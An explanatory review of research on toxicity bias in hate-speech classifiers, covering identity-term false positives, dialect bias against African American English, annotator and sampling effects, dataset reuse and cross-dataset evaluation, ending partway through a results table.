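# Does toxicity bias transfer between datasets and models?

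## What does it mean for toxicity bias to move from one source to another?

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels or scores text as toxic, hateful, abusive or offensive. News sites and social networks use these models to hide comments or flag them for human moderators, and AI developers use them to filter training text and grade chatbot output. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports a peak load of 500 million requests a day. The service closes at the end of 2026.

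These models make systematically different errors on text that mentions particular social groups or comes from their members, which is called toxicity bias. For example, an early classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave an unreasonably high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Slides about the same work, on the Data Council conference website, show a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today".

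The bias could come from the comments in the training data, the people who labelled them, the general web text used to pretrain the model, or an older classifier whose output someone reused. A developer needs to know the source because cleaning the labelled comments may not remove bias that came from a pretrained model. If two classifiers picked up the same bias separately, repairing one won't fix the other.

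### How a toxicity classifier is built

Toxic comments are scarce, so when developers collect comments at random, a model has few toxic examples to learn from. On Twitter, no more than 3% of posts are toxic, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022). In *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon took 37,611 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and found that only 0.9% contained a personal attack. They then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks, and 16.9% of those contained one. Such shortcuts, especially searches for offensive keywords, are one way for bias to enter a dataset.

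People then label the comments. In Wulczyn and colleagues' study, at least ten crowdworkers judged each comment, and their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling adds its own bias, for example when labellers mistake African American English for hostility.

Most recent classifiers start from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned to predict words in a very large collection of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the network on labelled comments to separate toxic ones from harmless ones. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on just under 130,000 Wikipedia comments. A classifier like theirs learns about the word "gay" first from general web text, which has no toxicity labels, and then from the labelled comments.

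### The Wikipedia case

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw gave the first clear account of how a single word can make a model label a harmless comment as toxic. They trained a convolutional network, a type of model that large language models have since displaced, on 127,820 talk page comments. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

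The problem came from how often identity terms, words that name a social group, appeared in toxic comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic. If the same share held in the training data, roughly 58% of the comments with the word "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A model trained on few harmless uses of the word can reduce its training error by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Length made the problem worse for short, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because toxic comments also tended to be short.

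Dixon and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, to the training data. The additions made the most affected identity terms appear in harmless text about as often as other words did. They also balanced the additions by length. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to test whether extra data alone would have the same effect.

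### Measuring the bias

The basic measure is the false positive rate, or FPR: the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags. The FPR gap compares this rate for one group or identity term with the rate overall or for another group. Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps for all their terms, ignoring whether each was above or below the overall rate, and called the total the false positive equality difference:

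FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPRₜ is the false positive rate on comments that contain the term t. A perfectly even classifier has an FPED of zero.

Suppose 1,000 harmless comments contain a certain term and the classifier flags 120 of them, while it flags 4% of harmless comments overall. The rate for the term is 12%, a gap of 8 percentage points, so the term adds 0.08 to the FPED. Steed and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference, which here is 3. The choice of measure can matter, because rates of 3% and 1% also give a ratio of 3 but a gap of only 2 points.

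Suppose those 1,000 comments belong to a test set of 100,000 harmless comments, of which the classifier wrongly flags 4,000. If a developer reduced the rate of wrong flags to 4% for comments containing the term, there would be 80 fewer wrong flags, and the overall rate would fall from 4% to 3.92%. The change would be easy to miss in a single accuracy figure, even though people who use the term would face a third as many wrong flags as before.

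The same thing happened in the Wikipedia experiment. Dixon and colleagues measured general performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. They measured bias on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, that they made by inserting identity terms into fixed phrases.

| Training data | FPED, artificial sentences | AUC, artificial sentences | AUC, ordinary comments |
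|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| With random passages added | 77.72 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| With identity-term passages added | 52.94 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The balanced data cut the FPED by 29%, while AUC on ordinary comments barely moved. The random passages did not help at all, so the improvement came from the kind of text and not from its quantity. (The FPED totals look too large, since 51 terms can add at most 1 each. They are probably sums over the ten models that the team trained for each version. In that case the typical term lay about 15 points from the overall rate before the repair and about 10 after it.)

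An FPED depends on the list of terms and on the score at which the classifier starts to flag text, so totals from different studies are rarely comparable. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) proposed measures that do not require a cut-off score. The test sentences also call for caution, as a recent audit of large language models illustrates.

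*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detection. All four exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that a model classifies correctly. Yet one of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. Much of that difference arose because the suite includes reclaimed slurs, insults that a group's members have turned into friendly or proud words, for only some groups. These slurs accounted for 8 of the model's 13 wrong flags for Black people. On sentences that were identical except for the group's name, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. A larger gap on a second test set is therefore weak evidence that a bias has grown or moved, unless the sentences are comparable.

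False negatives, the toxic comments that a classifier misses, need the same attention. Another model in the audit, Hy4 Preview, had a miss rate 8.3 points higher for hateful statements about women than for the same statements about other groups.

### Bias inside a model and bias in its decisions

All the measures so far concern extrinsic bias, which is unequal errors between groups in the finished classifier. Intrinsic bias is biased associations inside a pretrained model before it is adapted to a task. Many researchers call extrinsic bias "downstream" and intrinsic bias "upstream".

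The most common intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses get similar lists. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, the test computes

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

where cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It then compares the totals for words associated with two groups. In newer models a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it, so Steed and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank test. RoBERTa completed short statements about, say, a gay or Muslim person, and a second model scored how negative the 20 likeliest completions were.

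Extrinsic bias is the bias people experience when a system is applied to them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) note that a hate speech detector can harm a group by censoring its harmless speech or by letting through abuse aimed at it. Intrinsic measures would still be useful if they predicted such errors. To test this, the team raised and lowered the bias in two types of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and built systems with them, including hate speech detectors in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation between WEAT, an intrinsic measure, and extrinsic bias.

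The two measures may have covered different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching word lists. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but there was still little or none for hate speech detection.

One result from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggests that embeddings can affect a classifier's bias. With unaltered fastText embeddings, their English detector was 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, precision being the share of flagged comments that deserve the flag. With word2vec embeddings, it was 4 points more precise on hate speech against women. Changing the embeddings reversed the bias, and WEAT, an intrinsic measure, predicted the change poorly. So a weak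 correlation between an intrinsic and an extrinsic measure can mean that no bias passed from the embeddings to the classifier, or that the intrinsic measure missed the bias that did.

The meaning of "intrinsic" bias has also become less clear. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, describe how the term first referred only to the geometry of embeddings, then to word probabilities, and later, for some researchers, to anything measured before fine-tuning. When people give a language model instructions without fine-tuning it, there is no obvious point where intrinsic bias ends.

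### Routes that bias could take

Bias moves from a source to a target. The source is the dataset, model or tool that the bias may come from, and the target is whatever it may reach. Bias could move from one to the other by at least five routes.

- *From a pretrained model to a classifier.* Associations from general text survive fine-tuning and affect which comments the classifier flags. Steed and colleagues call this the bias transfer hypothesis.
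- *From one labelled dataset to another.* A developer fine-tunes a model on one collection of toxic comments and then on a second, and errors from the first round persist. A correction could travel the same way.
- *From one language to another.* A classifier learns from English comments and then judges text in another language. Garg and colleagues discuss the case of Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, where a model should recognise new local insults without also flagging neutral words that happened to be frequent in toxic English comments.
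- *From a pretrained model to a prompted answer.* A language model judges comments on the strength of written instructions alone. This route has become more important as platforms replace Perspective API with language models that receive the moderation policy in the prompt, a shift that Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe. None of the eight systems they audited reliably agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases of pretrained models can carry over into prompted tasks, though *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) calls the wider evidence on intrinsic and extrinsic bias mixed.
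- *From a model's output to new training data.* Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective API to filter the text that language models learn from, and they note that the service also supplied labels. Its scores can even serve as an input to another classifier. *Toxic Bias* (2023) mentions a hate speech detector built this way and warns that Perspective's biases could leak into it.

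Two systems connected by one of these possible paths may have the same bias for a reason unrelated to it, so the path alone is not evidence that bias moved between them.

### Transfer and shared bias

Two research teams that never exchange data could search Twitter with similar lists of slurs and both end up with datasets in which identity terms appear too often in toxic posts. Both teams' classifiers might then flag "I am a gay man" as toxic. This would be shared bias, where two sources acquire the same bias separately from a common cause. In bias transfer, the target has the bias because of the source, and the bias would be weaker or absent without that source.

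A common cause can easily look like transfer. Steed and colleagues point out that the same "cultural artifacts" appear in both pretraining text and fine-tuning data. If people across the web use "gay" as an insult, a pretrained model will associate the word with hostility, and toxic comments collected for fine-tuning will often contain it. Intrinsic and extrinsic bias would then be correlated across identity terms, even if fine-tuning had erased everything the model learned in pretraining.

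To tell the two cases apart, we can ask whether the target would be less biased if the source had been different. In the ideal experiment, a researcher trains the target twice, once with the suspect source and once with a substitute that lacks the bias, and keeps everything else fixed. The difference in bias between the two results is the part that transferred. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier's FPR gap is 8 points when it starts from a biased pretrained model and 7 points when it starts from a neutral one. Then 1 point transferred and the other 7 came from somewhere else, most likely the labelled comments, even if the pretrained model's associations closely resemble the classifier's errors.

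*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration of the method, using images. The researchers started with a model trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The model treated a round yellow shape as a sign of a tennis ball. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with no tennis ball category. The resulting model still reacted to yellow circles pasted onto the pictures, but a model trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. The bias therefore probably came from the source model, rather than from a cause common to both the source and fine-tuned models.

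Toxicity data seldom give such a clear result, because the target usually has a bias of its own. A classifier trained only on the Wikipedia comments already flags harmless uses of "gay", so a study has to measure how much bias a pretrained model adds. It is also hard to make that comparison fair. When Steed and colleagues left out pretraining, their toxicity classifier's accuracy dropped from 94.3% to 67.4%, and a change in its bias could have come from the lower accuracy.

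The source of the bias is harder to identify when the pretrained model and the labelled comments are each sufficient to produce it. If researchers replace only one, the other will still bias the classifier against the word, and the result would suggest that the replaced source contributed nothing. Only an experiment that varies both, separately and together, can reveal the overlap.

The repair by Dixon and colleagues is a partial test of the same kind, applied to a classifier's own training data. They changed the labelled comments, kept the network's design the same and saw the bias fall, which shows that the imbalance was a cause. But the FPED fell by 29%, so most of the bias remains unexplained. Perhaps the 4,620 added passages from encyclopedia articles were too few, or too unlike talk page comments, to undo the association.

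Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a closed system because they cannot retrain the model on different comments to see which error gaps disappear. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers could measure the bias of Perspective API but could not attribute it to a source, because Jigsaw disclosed too little about the data and the labelling. To let research continue after the shutdown, they have released the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which others can use to measure error gaps.

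## Do separately built toxicity datasets have the same biases?

Separately built toxicity datasets share some biases. Classifiers trained on different teams' Twitter datasets tend to flag African American English (AAE) more often than other English. Other biases are specific to one dataset. For example, a classifier trained on one popular dataset treated most tweets about football as abusive. The dialect bias is much harder to trace to its source than a bias as odd as this, because several teams could have introduced it independently.

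### Collecting the posts

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared how six teams collected enough abuse to train a classifier. Three started with a roughly random sample and then increased the share of abuse. Wulczyn and colleagues, for example, added comments from blocked users. The other three chose topics or search terms likely to turn up abuse, which largely determined what their posts were about.

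Wiegand and colleagues also estimated how much of the abuse was explicit, meaning the post contained at least one word from a list of abusive words. Implicit abuse uses sarcasm, jokes or stereotypes instead.

| Dataset | Text source | Sampling | Abusive posts | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
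| Razavi | Mixed | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Mixed | By topic | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | By topic | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | By topic | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

F1 combines precision with recall, the share of abusive posts that a classifier catches. The scores here are for a simple classifier trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset. Explicit abuse is easier to learn, so F1 mostly falls as the share of abuse that is explicit falls. The Waseem and Hovy dataset, by far the most widely used of the six at the time, was an exception. More than half of its abuse seemed to be implicit, yet the classifier's F1 was 80.5.

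It turned out that the classifier had a shortcut. To find it, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a post is to be abusive if it contains the word:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [ P(abuse | word) ÷ P(abuse) ]

The top word was "commentator", followed closely by "football" and "announcer". Waseem and Hovy's search had collected many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a lot of those were sexist. When Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Deleting 25 such words from the dataset lowered the F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7.

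The other topic samples had their own biases. In the Warner dataset, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 uses of "Jew" were in abusive posts, more than five times the dataset's overall rate of abuse. In the Kumar dataset, common Arabic first names correlated strongly with abuse.

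The Founta dataset, which came closest to a random sample of Twitter, had no such topic words near the top. Its ten highest-ranked words were all insults or swear words, but two were forms of the n-word ending in "-a" or "-as", which many AAE speakers use in a friendly or neutral way. Broader sampling removed the bias involving football but not the bias against AAE.

A few prolific authors can distort a dataset too. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can then score well by recognising one person's style and favourite subjects. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author.

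The six datasets they compared differ in platform as well as in sampling, which weakens the comparison. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both sampling methods to the same text. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from two large collections, one from Wikipedia's talk pages and one from the commenting platform Civil Comments. For the topic samples, they kept posts containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". The table gives the F1 score on abusive posts.

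| Text source | Boosted random sample | Topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect, as Wiegand and colleagues had found. Changing the text source lowered the score by 23 to 32 points, while changing the sampling method lowered it by only 5 to 14. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source matters more than the sampling strategy. The choice of topic also mattered, since the score rose by ten points when they narrowed the Civil Comments search to the single word "Trump".

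Razo and Kübler measured how well a classifier finds abuse but did not check which groups' harmless posts it wrongly flags, so their result is weaker evidence about toxicity bias than it seems. Their two collections also had different kinds of label, so "text source" includes differences in labelling as well as platform.

They did find a problem with the explicit shares in the first table. The word list that Wiegand and colleagues used matched 91% of the abusive Wikipedia comments, but also 77% of the harmless ones. Three native speakers checked a shorter version of the list and kept only 151 of its 551 words, removing words such as "aloof" and "gossip". With the cleaned list, the explicit share was almost the same under both sampling methods, at 64% and 65%. Part of the apparent contrast between the six datasets may therefore come from the original list.

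### Labelling the posts

Bias can also enter a dataset through its annotators, the people who label the posts. The best-known evidence comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied the Founta dataset and another Twitter dataset that Thomas Davidson and others published in 2017. Annotators had labeled the 24,783 tweets in the Davidson dataset as hate speech, offensive language or neither.

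Twitter users seldom state their dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a tool that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016. The tool uses the words in a tweet to estimate how likely the tweet is to be AAE. It was trained on about 60 million tweets with known locations to identify words typical of neighbourhoods with particular census demographics.

That estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and at 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. No single word was responsible for these correlations. When Sap and colleagues left out tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, for example, the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.38.

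They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors on held-out tweets:

- The Davidson classifier wrongly called 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive, against 9.0% of white-aligned tweets, meaning those in language typical of white neighbourhoods.
- The Founta classifier wrongly called 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, against 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.
- The errors in the other direction favoured white-aligned tweets. Of those that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, the Founta classifier passed 30.5% as normal, against 4.2% for AAE.

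These gaps are wide, but they don't show that the annotators were at fault. A search for swear words collects AAE tweets that contain them and misses ordinary ones, so even perfect annotators would label a large share of the AAE in the dataset offensive. The gaps could also understate the problem, because if annotators wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

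To isolate the annotators' role, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether each of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. All three groups judged the same tweets, so sampling cannot explain the drop.

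The cause is less clear. The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are usually harmless when members of a minority use them, which comes close to giving the answer. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment did not test whether AAE speakers would have needed the hint.

Annotators' ratings depend on their opinions as well as their knowledge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 follow-up in which Sap and others measured annotators' racist beliefs. Those with higher scores were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A team that hires such annotators gets both kinds of error in its dataset.

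Average ratings can hide these differences. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examined 44,813 ratings in a University of California, Berkeley hate speech dataset whose annotators had reported their race. White and non-white annotators' scores averaged almost the same, 0.07 and 0.03, on a scale where the typical spread was 2.3. However, the scale already corrects for each annotator's harshness, which would remove much of any gap between groups. The averages also don't show whether the groups objected to different comments, which is what the study set out to examine.

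Finally, teams disagree about what annotators should look for. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) compares the guidelines for several datasets. Waseem and Hovy treated a racial or sexist slur as grounds for calling a tweet hateful, while the Davidson team told annotators that an offensive word was not enough and that they should consider the context. The same person could therefore label a friendly use of a reclaimed slur as hate speech in one dataset but not in the other. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) also notes that some tweets labelled as hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's dataset would not qualify under the Davidson definition.

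### The same dialect bias in five datasets

Toxicity datasets differ in sampling, annotators and definitions, so their biases might differ too. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested this in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, using five English Twitter datasets, including one Davidson had helped build. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset and ran all five on the same tweets.

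The test tweets came from the collection used to build the dialect tool. Davidson and colleagues selected 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly black-aligned and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly white-aligned. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and, for each classifier, averaged the share of tweets put in each category across the samples. The table shows the abusive category that each classifier used most.

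| Dataset | How the team found tweets | Annotators | Category | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | 17 search terms | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016) | Same collection as above | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson (2017) | Hatebase, an online list of hate terms | US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
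| Golbeck (2017) | 10 search terms | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta (2018) | Random sample plus Hatebase | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The datasets had 11 abusive or spam categories in total, and the classifiers assigned black-aligned tweets to nine of them significantly more often. The clearest exception was racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, where most examples were anti-Muslim and the classifier flagged almost no tweets in either group. Having expert activists label the tweets did not remove the bias, since the classifier trained on their labels still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often.

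Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression on words and short phrases, and avoided pretrained embeddings because these might add a bias. The dialect bias therefore cannot have come from a pretrained model shared by all five classifiers. Sap and colleagues started from pretrained embeddings, so their experiment could not rule this out.

Word choice explains some of the gap. The "-a" spelling of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the word, most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among these tweets, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 41.8% of the black-aligned ones and 34.7% of the white-aligned ones as offensive, but it was less likely to label the black-aligned ones as hate speech. But among tweets with the word "b\*tch", the Founta classifier labeled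 black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, a larger ratio than for tweets in general.

In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) later searched the Founta data for topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. Two topics were especially common in abusive tweets, and one of them was strongly associated with African American English (AAE).

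### The problem of inferred dialect

The test tweets in the five-dataset study had no toxicity labels, so the percentages in the table are rates of flagging, not false positive rates. Yin and Zubiaga point out that treating the gap as bias assumes that offensive tweets are equally common in every style of language, which might not be true. Davidson and colleagues expected any real difference in racist language to be in the opposite direction, with less of it in tweets in African American English, since African Americans are often its targets. That argument is reasonable for racism, but it doesn't settle whether the gap is bias for categories such as "offensive", which include ordinary swearing.

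A more basic objection is that the dialect labels came from a tool rather than from the people who wrote the tweets. Both the tool and the toxicity classifiers rely on word frequencies. If the same swear words make a tweet look both more like AAE and more abusive, a gap could appear that has little to do with how classifiers treat AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

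Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The Davidson classifier gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio had been 2.1 with inferred dialect, but a smaller gap is expected here because many African Americans don't write AAE on Twitter, or do so only sometimes. The gap in the survey data is hard to blame on the dialect tool, but treating it as bias still assumes that both groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

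Garg and colleagues describe contrary evidence from a dataset by Huang and others, who determined authors' race from their Twitter profiles instead of their language. In that data, "b\*tch" and the n-word with "-a" were more strongly associated with white authors. But Huang and others used image recognition software to judge race from profile pictures, and Yin and Zubiaga warn that such software has racial biases of its own.

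At least one recent audit still relies on the same data as earlier studies. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that toxic-bert, a freely available classifier, scored AAE tweets as 1.8 times as toxic as tweets in standard American English. This suggests that the bias persisted after the simple classifiers of 2019. However, the 10,000 tweets for each dialect came from the collection that Davidson and colleagues had used, and the same tool labeled them. If that tool makes systematic errors, all these studies may agree because they share those errors.

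Asking speakers of African American English (AAE) is a better check because they can spot tweets that the tool has misclassified, which another round of word counting cannot do. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), annotators said whether they speak AAE, then judged whether each original tweet sounded like something they or someone they know might write.

### Evidence that one dataset influenced another

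Each classifier was trained on only one dataset, and all five teams used lists of words to find abusive tweets. The five results therefore fit shared bias as well as they fit bias that spread from the oldest dataset to the newer ones.

A claim that bias transferred from one dataset to another first needs evidence that the second project reused something from the first, such as its posts, labels, search terms or annotators.

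Unusual errors, unlike a bias against AAE, can help show whether two datasets share a source. When Sap and colleagues trained a simple model on the Davidson dataset, it treated "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" as signs that a tweet was *not* hate speech. These words are on the Hatebase list but are usually harmless, so searching for tweets with that list had brought in many innocent ones. If a second dataset gave the same odd result, its makers probably used the same list.

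The Davidson and Founta teams both searched with Hatebase, which makes it a documented link between two of the five datasets. It also helps to explain the dialect bias. The Davidson team started with thousands of terms from Hatebase, but people on Twitter used some of the terms associated with AAE much more than the rest, so AAE ended up over-represented. The two datasets share this source, but the bias did not pass from one to the other, since the Founta dataset would be the same if the Davidson dataset did not exist. To measure the effect of the Hatebase list, someone would have to rebuild both datasets with a different list.

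The two teams also hired annotators through the same crowdsourcing company, Figure Eight. This link is probably weak because the Davidson team's workers were in the United States and 48% of the Founta team's were in Venezuela, so few people can have labelled tweets for both.

Waseem's dataset is much more closely connected to Waseem and Hovy's. Of its tweets, 2,876 (42%) also appear in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and the rest came from the same original collection. New annotators labelled all of them. The second dataset could therefore inherit any bias from the search terms or the few prolific authors, but not directly from errors in the first set of labels. The gap in sexism flags was about as large after the relabelling as before. The bias may come from the tweets themselves, or both groups of annotators may have misread AAE in the same way.

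Later projects have reused labels as well. *LAHM* (2023), a multilingual hate speech dataset, combined keywords from Hatebase with labelled examples from ten public datasets. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) built a dataset for rewriting hateful posts in harmless language, and included every tweet that the Davidson annotators had labelled hate speech. It took posts from CreHate only if annotators in all five regions surveyed had called them hateful, which should remove some mistakes peculiar to one group of annotators. The Davidson tweets had no such filter, and Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a study that questioned 10–15% of the labels in that dataset and in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data.

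This kind of reuse is easy to overlook when counting datasets. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic data, lists 54 datasets but notes that some are versions of others with small changes, so a bias found in all 54 would not be 54 separate findings. When Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) merged English datasets for *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, they first removed near-duplicate tweets, because several teams had searched for similar words.

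*Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (2025), a review of 140 publications, cites evidence that merging toxicity datasets improves classification if they have similar definitions, content and hate words. But such similar datasets are also the most likely to have the same biases, which more data of the same kind will not correct.

An old dataset can influence a new one even if no posts or labels are copied. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, wanted to avoid keyword searches, which miss hate speech that doesn't contain the keywords. They trained five types of model on each of five earlier datasets, including those by Davidson, Golbeck, and Waseem and Hovy. The models then scored a large random sample of tweets. Tweets that scored high enough on any model went into a pool, and crowdworkers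 labelled a random selection of them.

People still judged which tweets were hateful, but models trained on the old datasets selected the tweets they judged. Of the 946 tweets that Rahman and colleagues set aside for testing, 637 (67%) contained a word from a standard list of hate words and profanity, although nobody had searched for those words. That share is almost certainly far higher than in ordinary Twitter traffic. The method found some hateful tweets that keyword searches would have missed, but only 15 of the 134 hateful test tweets had no word from the list.

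Rahman and colleagues recognised the dependence on earlier data and tried an alternative. They trained a model on ten labelled tweets, used it to choose which tweets people should label next, and retrained it as the labels came in. The model found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labelling effort. But the tweets it could choose from had already been selected by older models, so the trial could not show whether a dataset built this way from the start would be less biased.

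## What does testing on a second dataset reveal, and what does it miss?

Testing a classifier on a second dataset reveals how much of its score depended on peculiarities of the first, such as the football tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection. It can miss a bias that both datasets share, because the classifier's mistakes then either match the second dataset's labels or fall on kinds of comments that are rare in it. The test also can't show where a bias came from. Running a classifier on a second dataset doesn't transfer anything between the two datasets, so a high score is not evidence of such transfer.

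### How researchers run the test

Researchers call this method cross-dataset evaluation. They train one classifier on each dataset, run every classifier on every test set, and put the scores in a grid with training datasets as rows and test datasets as columns. The diagonal holds the usual scores, where training and test comments come from the same dataset.

The datasets first need matching labels, and most teams reduce them to two, toxic (or hateful) and harmless. This step can decide whether a dialect bias is visible at all. The Davidson dataset separates hate speech, offensive language and neither, and three teams reduced it in different ways:

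- Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, counted hate speech and offensive language together, which made 77% of the tweets abusive.
- In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados left out the tweets that were only offensive. Hate speech made up 25% of the rest.
- Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, discarded ambiguous labels and balanced the classes, which left 1,430 hateful and 1,430 harmless tweets.

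In this dataset, the label that correlated with AAE was "offensive." Excluding tweets with that label hides much of the bias, but counting them as abusive treats the annotators' mistakes as correct.

The next step is to remove duplicates, since a classifier can correctly label a tweet it was trained on without having learned anything general. Antypas and Camacho-Collados reduced words to their dictionary forms before comparing tweets, to catch copies with small changes in wording. It also helps to keep each author's posts on one side of the train-test split, for reasons explained below.

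Researchers then train the same type of model on each dataset and fill in the grid, usually with macro-F1 scores. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments, so both classes count equally however many comments each has.

A study of bias should also report, in each cell, the false positive rate and miss rate for every group, along with the number of comments used to calculate them. If a test set has only 12 harmless comments about Muslims, one wrong flag changes the false positive rate by about 8 percentage points. Most cross-dataset studies omit these figures, so readers can use their tables to see how well classifiers perform on a new dataset but can learn very little about which groups they misjudge.

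### What the scores look like

Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on four Twitter datasets. One, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), has 14,100 tweets, many of them political. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy test | Davidson test | Founta test | OLID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
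| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
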